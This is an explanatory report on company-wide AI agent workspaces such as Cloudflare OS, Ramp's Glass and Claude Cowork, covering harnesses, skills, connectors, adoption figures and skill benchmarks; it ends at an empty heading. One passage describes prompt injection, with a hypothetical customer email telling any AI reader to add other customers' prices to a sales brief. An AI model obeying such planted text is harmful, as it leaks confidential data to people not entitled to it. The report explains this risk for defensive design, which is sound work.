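# Company-wide AI agent workspaces: how they are built, and how they change safety and governance

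## What is a company agent workspace, and how does it differ from a chat assistant?

A company agent workspace is software, usually a web page, where employees hand work to an AI system. The system uses the company's vocabulary and procedures, has access to its internal databases, and can write and run code. An employee describes a result, such as a report or a change to a customer's record, and the system works through the steps. Since early 2026, some companies have given these workspaces to their whole staff, including salespeople and accountants as well as engineers. The best documented examples are Cloudflare OS, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built for its own employees and released as open source in August 2026; Glass, at the finance software company Ramp; and Claude Cowork, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sells to other companies. Most public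 accounts come from the companies that build or sell these products. These accounts are a fair guide to how the workspaces are built, but much weaker evidence that they work well or safely.

### The vocabulary

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks again until the task is done. An agent asked to move a meeting might search three calendars, find a free hour, send the invitations and check for replies. The operations the software offers the model, such as "search the calendar" or "send an invitation", are called tools.

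The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, information and permissions and runs the loop. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares it to the tack on a draft horse, which ties the animal's strength to a cart and also stops it from bolting. By de Macedo's definition, a harness needs a loop, tools, some management of what enters the model's input, and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components and note that the term has no settled definition. The choice of harness can greatly affect performance. In a test they cite of 50 programming tasks for mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though they caution that the comparison did not hold computing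 effort equal.

Companies keep the authoritative copy of each kind of data in a system of record, such as payroll software for salaries or a customer database for contracts. If a salary in somebody's spreadsheet differs from the one in payroll, the company goes by the payroll figure. A connector lets an agent read or change data in another system. For example, an agent can use one to find a colleague's free hours without anyone copying out the calendar. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing to an agent the data and operations a connector offers. A payroll connector might offer "look up a payslip" but not "change a salary".

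Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) specifies that the application running the model keeps the full conversation, while the program at the other end of each connector receives only what it needs for its own request. The payroll connector, for example, has no access to what the customer database returned. The agent has access to both, so data that the company keeps in separate systems can be combined in the workspace.

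A skill is a folder with written instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task, such as closing the company's books at the end of the month. The company's shared collection of skills is its skill library. The context layer is broader. It holds the company's curated terms, procedures and standards, and the workspace supplies it to every session, so that "active customer" means the same thing in an agent's report as it does in the finance department. Skills and context both reach the model as text, and Gertler and colleagues point out that such text guides a model without enforcing anything. For example, a skill that says "Never email a customer without approval" only advises the model. Enforcing the rule requires a control, such as a harness that holds the email until somebody clicks a button to approve it.

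Finally, the agent's code runs in an isolated runtime, a sealed computing environment with limited access to files and networks. If a script for tidying invoices deletes every file it can reach, only files inside that environment are lost. This protection is incomplete, because the agent may have permissions that let it do damage inside the environment, or to real records through a connector. Gertler and colleagues write that isolation and permissions fail independently.

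### The parts of a workspace

Jones and Carter's launch post, *Cloudflare OS*, lists five parts: agent sessions, persistent state, outputs and files, access to resources, and an isolated runtime for code.

A session is a stretch of work with the agent. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI agent workspace*, a design guide for customers, allows a session to be started by a person typing into a browser, an email, a message in the company's chat system, a schedule or a signal from another program. All of these lead to the same workspace and history.

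In Cloudflare's guide, persistent state includes the transcript as well as tasks, schedules, queued events and the employee's decisions about what the agent may do, and work continues after the browser disconnects. Files and finished outputs, such as documents, slides and spreadsheets, have their own store, which keeps earlier revisions. An agent can also build small apps with their own screens and databases, and a report can update as its live data sources change.

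In Cloudflare OS, an agent starts with no access to resources. It asks for a particular resource, and the employee grants or refuses the request. Neither the agent nor the code it writes can access the credential. The environment for running a brief script disappears after use, but the conversation, permissions and files remain.

Other vendors give much the same list. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and shares, each with files, code, tools and memory. According to Anthropic's guide for company administrators, Claude Cowork does its work either on Anthropic's servers or on the employee's own computer, where a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) isolates the code.

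### One request from start to finish

Suppose a salesperson has a call next week with a customer whose annual contract is about to run out. She opens her workspace and asks for a brief on the renewal. OpenAI reports that its own sales team uses an agent for similar work, pulling together call notes and account research and drafting follow-up emails. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record a Salesforce plugin for Claude, launched in September, with 37 ready-made sales skills.

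1. The agent session opens and restores the saved state. The workspace still holds the account plan from the spring, so she does not have to explain who the customer is.
2. The agent searches the skill library, finds a renewal-brief skill that the sales operations team wrote, and loads it. The skill lists the sections a brief must have and the size of discount that needs a manager's agreement. The context layer settles a smaller point, whether "users" means people with an account or people who logged in this month.
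3. Through one connector the agent reads the contract value, end date and usage records from the customer database, which is the system of record. Through another it reads the notes of recent calls. It does this with delegated access, which means with her permissions or fewer. If she cannot open accounts in another region, neither can her agent.
4. The usage records run to thousands of rows, more than it makes sense to put into the model's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. The agent instead writes a short program, which runs in the isolated runtime, matches the usage records to the call notes by customer and date, and returns a small table. The table puts a drop in usage in June next to a complaint from the same month.
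5. The agent writes a two-page document and the workspace saves it among the outputs. She corrects a figure and asks for a shorter opening.
6. She shares the brief with the support engineer who will join the call. The company may have closed the call notes to him even though the brief draws on them. In Cloudflare OS an intermediary called a gatekeeper checks his own access to the sources before he can view the result.

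The call notes could also contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a customer's email copied into the notes might include a line telling any AI system that reads it to add other customers' prices to the brief. The salesperson's request, the skill and the customer's email all reach the model through the same input, and the model may fail to keep them apart.

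### The workspace beside a chat assistant

The table compares the workspace with a chat assistant in its plainest form, which one person uses without connected systems.

| | Chat assistant used by one person | Company agent workspace |
|---|---|---|
| What can it read? | What the person types, pastes or uploads, and perhaps the public web | Workspace files, the context layer, and connected systems within the user's permissions |
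| What can it change? | Nothing outside the conversation | Files, records, messages and apps, sometimes only after approval |
| Whose instructions does it follow? | The user's and the vendor's | Those of the user, the vendor, the company's administrators and the colleagues who wrote the skills |
| What persists? | The transcript, and perhaps a memory of one person's preferences | Conversations, files, apps, schedules and permissions |
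| Who sees the output? | The user, who decides whether to pass it on | The user and anyone who has access to the shared workspace, document or app |
| Does it run unattended? | No, it answers when the person writes | Yes, on a schedule or after an event in a connected system |
| Who is responsible? | The person who uses the answer | At Cloudflare, the person or team that deployed the agent |

The last row records Cloudflare's policy, and other companies may choose differently. In *How we’re rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS*, Rhea, the company's chief information officer, states the rule as "The human owns the output." When an employee leaves, their manager becomes responsible for their agents. The rule is harder to apply fairly when a mistake came from a skill that someone in another department wrote.

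Three of the differences in the table carry most of the risk: the agent acts, colleagues share its parts, and its state lasts.

A wrong answer from a chat assistant does no harm until a person relies on it, but an agent with write access can put the wrong renewal date straight into the customer database, where the billing department will treat it as true. According to Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, a chat user is present for every turn and leaves with text, whereas a Cowork user describes the job once and comes back to a finished file or a completed action. The tutorial says Cowork requests approval before doing anything consequential, such as sending an email. Anthropic's guide for administrators also describes an "Automatically approve" mode, which employees may use unless the company turns it off, so how much a person sees before an action takes effect depends partly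 on settings.

Companies want sharing because it spreads the benefit of good work. If the sales operations team improves the renewal skill, every salesperson's next brief is better. A wrong definition of "users" in the same skill would reach every brief just as quickly, and readers would have little reason to suspect it because all the briefs would agree. Sharing can also expose information to people who should not see it. Jones and Carter report that this problem forced Cloudflare to redesign its first version. The company knew which tools an agent could call but not which records the agent had read, so it could not judge who should be allowed to open the result.

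Because a workspace has lasting state, the effects of a session can continue after it ends. OpenAI presents memory as one reason its workspace agents get better as teams use them, but the same memory can also store a mistaken correction. Permissions persist too. In Cloudflare's design, the workspace stores consent decisions and schedules, so an agent that runs unattended every Monday may keep using access that an employee granted for one urgent job.

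### A difference of degree

Very few people now use a chat assistant as limited as the one in the table's middle column, because vendors have been adding the missing features during 2026. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork in February. In July it let Claude send email and update files through its Microsoft 365 connector, if an organisation's administrators allow it. On 16 September it began making all of Cowork's features available in any conversation, starting with individual subscribers. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Cowork*, now describes every conversation as a chat that uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them.

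OpenAI also released an agent, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July, according to Shlok (2026). *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* examines the agent's memory, scheduling, skills and tools. The agent connects to Slack, Google Drive, email and customer databases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. The Decoder reported that it was available in the desktop app even to users on the free plan.

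One person with a private account can therefore assemble most of the parts of a workspace, and takes on some of the same risks. Prompt injection, for example, requires only an agent that reads a stranger's text and can act on it. A private account lacks the colleagues who write the skills, the administrators who set the permissions, and the systems of record that hold data about other people. Its user chooses which skills to install, whereas an administrator at a company that uses Claude can mark a plugin (a package of skills and connectors) as "required", which installs it for every member and prevents them from removing it.

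## Who has deployed one, and what did it achieve?

Cloudflare and Ramp have published the fullest accounts of giving an agent workspace to all employees. Employees at both companies already had AI tools, and the problem was connecting those tools to the company's systems.

### Cloudflare: from API keys to a workspace

Cloudflare was cautious about AI through 2025. Its staff had chat applications that answered questions, and they used AI for some help with routine code. Rhea dates the change to a few days at the end of that year, when better models and harnesses arrived. Hundreds of employees, many outside engineering, spent the quiet weeks around New Year experimenting.

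Early in 2026, someone in the sales organisation asked Rhea for API keys, the secret codes that let one program use another. The person had used AI to build what they called a SuperApp for the sales teams. To run it, they wanted live access to about a dozen systems of record and administrator rights over the process for deploying new software. Many similar requests followed. Such keys often give broad, long-lasting access, and Jones and Carter say it is dangerous to hand them out to people and agents.

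Rhea ran one programme for engineers and another for everyone else. AI let the engineers write code faster than colleagues could review it, so Cloudflare wrote its engineering standards into a guide called the Engineering Codex and set agents to check code changes, technical designs and incident reports against it.

For everyone else, Cloudflare began with what Rhea calls "an early mistake": it gave them the engineers' tools with slightly friendlier screens. A coding harness suits a person who works in one folder of code. It suits a salesperson badly, because a sales proposal is a one-off document that may draw on many systems. The tools were good at writing code, so people got code, and Rhea describes the result as "a flood of vibe coded apps looking for a problem to solve". (Vibe coding means describing software to an AI and letting it write the program.)

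To find out which work people wanted done, his team then told all employees they could email tasks they disliked to a "magic AI email bot", which would reply with the finished work. A small group of people actually answered the emails, using AI tools. Rhea found that employees who believed they were writing to a machine rarely sent it ideas for apps but readily sent it their chores. Over thousands of sessions, the group saw which requests recurred. It wrote skills and context files for those requests, worked out which data each job needed, and decided what the output should look like. Rhea says staffing the address was "miserable", and the group stopped once it thought it had covered enough of the common jobs.

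In May 2026 Cloudflare gave every employee the first version of Cloudflare OS, a harness that ran on the company's servers and opened in a browser. Employees could start any of the collected skills with a click and see the resulting document or slides in a panel beside the conversation. Jones and Carter list several problems with this version: people worked in private workspaces, the apps they made were static, sharing could expose data to colleagues who had no right to see it, and routine jobs cost too much. For example, Rhea's morning report on the IT help desk used thousands of tokens (the units of text that model vendors charge for) to rebuild charts that had barely changed since the day before.

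The rebuilt version can turn such a job into an ordinary program that calls a model only for steps that need judgement, and Rhea's report now loads without using any tokens. Each document or app also runs as a separate copy. Lead architect Kenton Varda says an employee can therefore ask an agent to add a feature without changing anyone else's copy (InfoQ, 2026).

Cloudflare released this version as open source on 5 August 2026. In SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Cloudflare OS* (2026), chief executive Matthew Prince says the company took "years" to get there, while Rhea writes of "the last several months". The shorter period fits the rest of Rhea's own chronology better, though Prince may be counting the older Cloudflare products on which the system is built. On 1 October, Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a version that it will run for customers.

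### Ramp: from adoption to Glass

Ramp had pushed AI much harder. It reported that in 2025 every employee had ChatGPT Enterprise, the search tool Perplexity, and the document software Notion with its built-in agents. Diego Zaks, who runs design at Ramp, told the podcast State of Play that colleagues first thought Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was too expensive to give to salespeople. The chief technology officer overruled them.

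Ramp (2026) reported in *We Built Every Employee at Ramp Their Own AI Coworker* that 99% of the company had adopted AI tools, but most people were stuck. To get further, they had to type commands into a terminal, install packages and configure MCP connectors one by one. The few who managed this had very different setups and no way to share what they had learned.

Glass, a desktop app that Ramp described publicly in April 2026, removes most of that work. Zaks recalls that the company pushed it to everyone's computer, so nobody had to download it. Employees sign in once with their company account and can then connect each of Ramp's tools with a click. A salesperson can ask for the main points of a recorded call, have the agent add details from the customer database, and get a draft follow-up email.

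Ramp's skill library, the Dojo, held more than 350 skills in April. Employees write them, and Ramp keeps earlier versions and reviews changes as it would for code. Few people will browse 350 skills, so a guide called the Sensei recommends some based on a person's role, connected tools and recent work, and a new account manager might see five.

Glass also uses the accounts an employee connects to build a memory of their current projects and the people they work with. Every 24 hours it checks past sessions, Slack messages, Notion pages and the calendar for changes. Employees can schedule tasks, which run on their own laptops, according to the newsletter Department of Product.

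Ramp gave its staff AI tools and pressured them to use them. Ramp's *How to get your company AI pilled* (2026) describes mandatory AI use, usage tracking, leaderboards, unlimited budgets and a hackathon with 700 participants. Ramp ranks employees on four levels, from those who sometimes use ChatGPT to those who build systems for others. Employees who stay on the lowest level and do not start learning on their own "will most likely not be at the company". Zaks adds that performance reviews have a heading for AI fluency.

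Zaks thinks personal coaching made the biggest difference. He gives the example of an account manager who spent 30 to 40 minutes after every meeting writing a summary email. Zaks sat beside him and had him start Claude with its permission prompts switched off. Whenever the account manager asked how to do something, Zaks told him to ask Claude. Within 40 minutes they had automated the email, though the account manager still had to paste in the transcript and send the result.

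### The choices a company faces

Companies can now buy a workspace, such as Claude Cowork or OpenAI's workspace agents, instead of building one. Four days after Ramp's post about Glass, the AI company Cognition published *How to Make a Company AI-Native (without building anything)* (2026), which presents Cognition's agent, Devin, as a ready-made equivalent.

When the podcast's host asked why Ramp had not bought Cowork, Zaks answered that the tool "needs to be really good at ramp", with secure access to Ramp's data, its knowledge base and the skills its people write. Glass includes a skill that writes marketing copy the way Zaks does, for example. This is a good argument for curating a company's knowledge but a weaker one for building the software around it, because a company can load its own skills and connectors into Cowork too. Ramp is more selective about sales tools, which it builds in-house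 only when they bring a competitive advantage, according to a company speaker whose talk the software vendor Deepline wrote up.

A company that builds its own workspace also has to keep rebuilding it. Ramp reports that many of the tools it shipped in January 2026 were obsolete by April, and that it has become used to tools lasting only weeks. It can keep up because it has many engineers and treats AI as central to its business. A firm with a small IT department might end up maintaining an outdated workspace while its vendor's competitors offer newer ones.

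Cloudflare OS falls between building a workspace and buying one. Anyone may take the code and change it, but it runs in a Cloudflare account on Cloudflare's services, so Cloudflare gains if others adopt it. One reader quoted by InfoQ doubted that it would become the standard choice. He found it easier to imagine Google or Microsoft copying whatever works and connecting it to the business data they already hold. Companies that adopt the software also need to curate skills and connect internal systems, which took Cloudflare's own team thousands of emails. Cloudflare's partners Presidio and Happy Cog offer to help customers with this work.

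Deployments also differ in where the agent runs. Glass runs on the employee's own machine, where it can open and change local files, but a scheduled task presumably has to wait if the laptop is asleep. Rhea prefers the cloud partly because his colleagues no longer walk around the office with their laptops half open to keep a job running. He also argues that a temporary cloud session contains only the data an employee brings into it, while an agent on a laptop may be able to reach everything stored there. Cowork can run in either place.

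The two companies disagree most about how much freedom to give a beginner. Ramp wants everyone to have the full range of features, with the difficult configuration hidden, and rejects the usual advice to simplify a product for non-technical staff. Cloudflare had tried something close to that and ended up with many pointless apps, so it started over with a menu of known jobs. Their approaches have since become more similar, as Cloudflare now lets any employee build apps and Ramp's Sensei gives newcomers a short list to start from.

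### What the published figures count

Cloudflare and Ramp supplied all the figures below.

| Figure | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 hours saved in a month | Rhea | An estimate for sales staff, on tasks such as planning territories and writing proposals |
| More than 4,000 apps and tools in 30 days | Rhea | Everything that users of Cloudflare OS created |
| 99.5% of staff active | Ramp | Use of any AI tool, not only Glass |
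| 84% of staff weekly | Ramp | Use of coding agents |
| More than 1,500 apps in six weeks | Ramp | Apps on an internal platform, from over 800 builders |
| 12% of code changes | Ramp | Changes that non-engineers proposed with a separate coding agent, Ramp Inspect, as a share of all that people initiated |

The hours are the closest of these to a measure of benefit. Ten thousand hours is roughly what 60 full-time employees work in a month, which would be a substantial saving for a sales department. But the estimate depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken by hand, and Rhea does not explain how Cloudflare made its guess. If a salesperson who would have written one territory plan now asks for five because they are easy to get, counting all five as savings overstates the gain. The time people spend checking and correcting the plans also has to be subtracted. Zaks's account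 manager is a better case to measure because he wrote the same email after every meeting and knew how long it took.

Even real time savings matter only if people use the time for something valuable. For a sales team, that would mean winning or keeping more customers, and Rhea reports no figure for this. Ramp's chief executive, Eric Glyman, gives a slightly closer measure in *Customer Q&A*, an interview published by the financial technology company Plaid. He says that within a year of Ramp first using AI to write sales emails, one sales representative was booking about eight times as many meetings a day. Booked meetings are an outcome rather than a count of activity, but the figure covers only one man, whom Glyman chose as an example, and the work began with GPT-3, years before Glass.

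App counts are even weaker evidence. Cloudflare had 5,156 full-time staff at the end of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Era*, and cut more than 1,100 jobs in May, so 4,000 apps in 30 days is about one for each remaining employee. Some surely help. Rhea mentions an app that tracks laptop replacements and a report that diagnosed a bottleneck in purchasing. But a few months earlier he had treated a flood of new apps as a sign of failure, and a count cannot show whether the later ones solve real problems. The number of people who opened an app again a month later would be more useful. At Ramp, where tools often last only weeks, that number might be low.

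Ramp's 99% adoption figure describes the company before Glass, when most people were stuck, so it cannot be a result of Glass. Cognition's summary lists it straight after the product's features, as if Glass had produced it. High use is also unsurprising at a company that tracks it, ranks people by it and warns those who fall behind.

Some sources overstate these figures when repeating them. The host of State of Play says that 99.5% of Ramp's staff use AI "every day", but Ramp wrote only "active". He also reports 12% of proposed code changes as 12% of production code, but the two shares can differ because changes vary in length. InfoQ attributes Cloudflare's 4,000 apps to non-technical staff, but Rhea wrote only "users". Cloudflare's own launch posts also differ slightly. Jones and Carter say that thousands of people use the workspace every day, while Rhea says that thousands use it every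 week.

Rhea reports that in four months Cloudflare's review agents flagged nearly 250,000 potential problems, blocked 16,000 code changes and caught architectural issues in almost 600 designs. These numbers could mean that the agents stopped many bugs, that AI was producing a lot of bad code, or that the agents often raised false alarms. To tell these apart, someone would have to check a sample of the flags and count how many were right.

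Glyman says that companies are spending far more on tokens than they expected, even as employees say they cannot work without the tools. Rhea gives the example of someone who spends $20 every hour to summarise an inbox, which would come to $160 over an eight-hour day. Cloudflare can now set budgets and send routine jobs to cheaper models, but Rhea gives no total cost to compare with the 10,000 hours.

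Agents can also annoy their users' colleagues. On 1 August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reposted a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about employees there who connect ChatGPT to Slack. Brockman wrote that people really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. Usage counts would miss this problem because they would include the request as another successful session.

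Cloudflare and Ramp each gave their workspace to everyone, so neither had a comparison group for measuring its effect. A fair test would have given it to some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and compared their sales, errors and turnaround times. Comparisons between companies don't establish the effect either. The host of State of Play cites data on American businesses from Ramp, which sells tools for managing AI spending. Revenue grew by 27% a year at heavy AI users and by 3% at companies that spent nothing on AI. But fast-growing companies have more money to spend on new software, so the growth may explain the AI spending rather than the other way round.

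### The job cuts at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's job cuts came in the same month as the company-wide release. In *Building for the future*, Prince and Zatlyn told staff that the company's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months and that it had to reorganise around AI. They said the cuts were not meant to save money or to judge anyone's performance. ITPro's *‘Today’s actions are not a cost-cutting exercise’* (2026) puts the cuts at around 20% of the workforce, when revenue had just grown by 34% in a year.

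Cloudflare was prepared to run a growing business with a fifth fewer people, but this may not be strong evidence that the agents work. ITPro cites a January 2026 study by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which found that companies use AI as a convenient excuse for cuts with more traditional causes, such as overhiring or poor results. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the same point in an interview that Fortune (2026) quotes, saying that large companies are overstaffed and "now they all have the silver bullet excuse: Ah, it's AI."

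Neither Andreessen nor Oxford Economics was examining Cloudflare specifically, and Prince and Zatlyn may well have believed what they wrote. But the 600% figure measures use, mostly from before all employees had the workspace, and the savings that Rhea reports came later. The cuts also make the later adoption figures harder to interpret, because employees who had just seen a fifth of their colleagues lose their jobs in cuts attributed to AI had good reason to be seen using it.

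## How do shared context and skills work?

Companies such as Cloudflare and Ramp teach agents their procedures through written instructions, without retraining the model. A support manager can change how every agent handles a complaint by editing a document. Getting the right document to the agent at the right moment is harder, and so is finding out whether the document improves the work.

### What a skill contains

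In the published format, Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with at least one file, named SKILL.md. The invented example below is for triaging support tickets, which means deciding how urgent each ticket is and which team should deal with it. The folder holds four files:

```
support-ticket-triage/
    SKILL.md
    scripts/find_duplicates.py
    references/product-areas.md
    assets/first-reply.txt
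```

SKILL.md contains this text:

```
---
name: support-ticket-triage
description: Sets the urgency of new support tickets and assigns
  each to a team. Use when someone asks to triage, prioritise or
  route tickets.
---
1. Read the ticket. Look up the customer's plan in the customer
   database.
2. Run scripts/find_duplicates.py. If an open ticket reports the
   same fault, link the two and stop.
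3. Set the urgency.
   P1: the customer cannot use the product, or data may have leaked.
   P2: a main feature fails and there is no workaround.
   P3: everything else.
4. Find the responsible team in references/product-areas.md.
5. Draft a reply from assets/first-reply.txt, with the response time
   for the customer's plan. Do not send it.
```

Special cases
- An angry tone does not raise the urgency.
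- If no team fits, assign the ticket to the support lead and
  explain why.
```

The lines between the dashes help an agent find the skill. The name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. This one includes "prioritise" and "route" because an employee might use either word instead of "triage". Agent Skills gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. An agent that had to fill in a PDF form could only guess whether that skill would help.

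The instructions come after the second row of dashes. They can take any form, though the specification recommends steps, examples and common edge cases. The most useful instructions contain information that a capable model could not work out for itself. For example, a model can tell that a customer is angry, but not that the company has decided to disregard anger.

The other three files are optional. Scripts hold code for repetitive work, such as comparing a new ticket with every open one, so that the model doesn't have to read them all. References hold documents that the agent consults when needed, such as the list of product areas. Because that list has its own file, someone can update it whenever the company reorganises without changing the procedure. Assets hold templates and other fixed material. An author can also add a licence, software requirements, a version number and, as an experimental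 feature, a list of tools that the agent may use without asking.

Most skills are simpler than this one. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 public skills and found that 60% contained only a SKILL.md file.

### Loading only what the task needs

An agent can follow a skill only if its text is in the model's context window. Loading every skill in full would fill the window with instructions for other jobs, so agents load skills in stages. According to Anthropic's account of the format, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill when a session starts. If an employee then asks for help with the morning's tickets, the agent matches the request to a description and opens that skill's SKILL.md. It opens the list of product areas only when it reaches step 4.

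Suppose a company has 350 skills, about as many as Ramp had in April, and each skill's name and description take 100 tokens while its full instructions take 3,000. All the names and descriptions together take 35,000 tokens. All the full instructions take 1.05 million, which is too many even for a context window of a million tokens. An agent that reads every name and description and then opens one skill uses 38,000.

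The figure of 100 tokens per description matches the specification's estimate. The 3,000 tokens per full skill are within its recommended limit of 5,000 but well above the median of about 1,200 in Li and colleagues' sample. At that median, 350 full skills would take 420,000 tokens, while their descriptions alone would take 35,000, a twelfth as many. Longer descriptions would take more. If each used all 1,024 characters allowed, the 350 descriptions would take roughly 90,000 tokens in each session.

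Staged loading also means the agent chooses a skill based on a description of only a few sentences. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents usually found the skills they needed, but no task came with more than seven skills. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research on larger libraries in which agents failed because they chose the wrong skill. A company with separate skills for triage, escalation and complaints could easily have this problem, because all three descriptions would mention unhappy customers. Researchers have begun to test skill selection by itself. A survey, *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), lists a benchmark with 75 requests and about 80,000 candidate skills.

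### Running a shared library

Ramp keeps its library in Git, software programmers use to track changes to code. Suppose a support engineer wants to add a fourth urgency level to the triage skill. She proposes the change, a colleague compares the old and new text line by line, and the new version enters the library once he approves it. If tickets then start going to the wrong team, the company can look up what changed and restore the earlier text.

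The triage skill needs connectors to the ticketing system and the customer database. A plugin packages the skill with these connectors, so a new member of the support team gets everything in one step. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* announced private marketplaces, which let a company distribute plugins to its own staff. Anthropic also supplies plugins for departments such as human resources and finance, and companies can adapt them.

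Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* explains how an administrator runs such a marketplace. Teams that work with code can connect a Git repository, and Claude copies new versions of their plugins from it. Other teams can upload a file. For each plugin, the administrator decides whether to install it for everyone, list it for people to add themselves, hide it or make it compulsory. Customers on the Enterprise plan can set this separately for each group, for example by installing the triage plugin for support staff and only listing it for salespeople. If someone belongs to two groups, the more permissive setting applies. Anthropic warns that the groups are not a security boundary, so members of a group may still be able to use a plugin that is hidden from them.

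Administrators can also see how many people used each skill or plugin in the past 30 days, which helps them find the ones nobody needs. For skills that employees made for themselves, administrators can see descriptive details and sharing status but not the files, so they would struggle to spot a faulty skill.

Ramp's Sensei, which recommends skills, and Anthropic's group settings both spare employees from browsing the whole library. The Sensei can respond when an employee's work changes. Group settings are cruder, but they give everyone on the support team the same triage procedure. They can also save tokens, because Claude loads descriptions only for installed skills.

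### Company context, search and memory

Agents get company knowledge in other ways too.

| | What it holds | Who maintains it | When the agent receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context layer | Terms, standards and general procedures | People the company appoints | In every session |
| Skill | The procedure for one kind of task | Usually the team that does the task | When the agent opens it |
| Document search | Whatever employees have written | The authors, if anyone | When the agent searches |
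| Personal memory | One employee's projects, colleagues and preferences | Software, automatically | In that employee's sessions |

All four could help with one support ticket. The context layer defines "enterprise customer", the triage skill sets out the steps, a search finds the report on last Tuesday's outage, and the memory records that this employee handles the German accounts.

Programmers had a simple form of the context layer before companies built workspaces. They put a file such as AGENTS.md in a folder of code, and their agents read it before starting work. The non-engineers Rhea describes have no single folder for such a file, so a workspace has to supply the context itself. Cloudflare keeps context and skills in one shared library, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of convenience. The main consideration is token use, because text in the context layer uses tokens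 in every session, even when it is irrelevant. A definition that many tasks need still belongs there. If 40 skills each had their own definition of "enterprise customer", someone would eventually update some of them and miss the rest.

Document search, which engineers often call retrieval-augmented generation, finds passages related to a request and adds them to the model's input. It covers far more material than anyone could curate and needs little upkeep. But a search for the refund policy may return the current policy, last year's policy and a draft that the company rejected, and the agent must work out which applies. Li and colleagues also distinguish the facts that search provides from the procedures in a skill. For example, an agent may learn from an outage report what happened on Tuesday, but not how to handle a ticket about the outage.

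Personal memory requires the least effort. Glass updates it daily and uses it to point the agent to relevant Slack channels, documents and project tickets, which Ramp says reduces the time the agent spends searching. Unlike a skill in the Dojo, this memory isn't reviewed by a colleague, so if Glass wrongly concludes that a cancelled project is still active, only the employee is likely to notice. The memory is also a detailed record of what the employee does all day, which raises privacy questions.

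### Do skills improve the work?

Li and colleagues built the SkillsBench benchmark to measure how much skills help. It has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, office work and software engineering, and most would take a specialist between one and four hours. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times with skills and three times without. A fixed program checked whether each result was correct.

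The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The harness mattered as well as the model. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the time in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

One task asked agents to use river flow records to find places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents improvised their statistics and passed in 1.9% of runs. The skill named the statistical distribution the United States Geological Survey uses for this purpose and gave the exact function calls, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The distribution was probably in the models' training data, but they needed the instruction to use it here. Much of a company's procedural knowledge is similar, in that an outsider would recognise the method but not know that the company requires it.

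A company should expect a smaller gain on its everyday work than the benchmark average. The organisers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. Gains were also smaller in the fields closest to ordinary company work. Scores rose from 40.5% to 53.0% on office tasks and from 42.0% to 70.8% on natural science tasks.

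Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, reran a version of the benchmark with three models in each of three harnesses. All nine combinations improved, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. This is good evidence that the effect is real on these tasks, but weak evidence about other tasks. Figures from different papers are also hard to compare, because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that version 1.1 shares only 79 of its 87 tasks with an earlier version, and some of those have new instructions or skills.

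Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. An agent read each task and wrote skills for it without solving it, then a fresh agent attempted the task with those skills. The table gives the pass rates.

| Harness and model | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
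| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. The researchers examined individual runs and found that the second agent often never opened the skills, so bad advice cannot explain all of the drop. In some runs, writing the skills displaced work on the task. When agents did use the skills, mistakes could carry over. For example, a skill for analysing radar signals replaced several checks with a script whose limits were too loose to catch its own implausible results.

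At a company, an employee is more likely to work through a task with an agent, correct it along the way and then ask it to write up the process as a skill. That skill would include the employee's corrections, which no agent in this experiment had. The results are a good reason not to let agents fill a skill library unsupervised, but they do not show that people must write every skill themselves.

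Better models may need some skills less. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) tested 58 skills in production use and found a clear average benefit, but also found that the benefit can shrink as the underlying model improves, even while total scores rise. This effect may also appear in SkillsBench, where skills added 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for the newer Opus 4.8 in the same harness. But GPT-5.5, which had the highest score without skills, still gained 15.8 points. Skills that teach a general method, such as flood statistics, are probably the most likely to become unnecessary. Even a better model can't guess a company's own rules, such as which discounts need a manager's approval.

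### When a skill makes the agent worse

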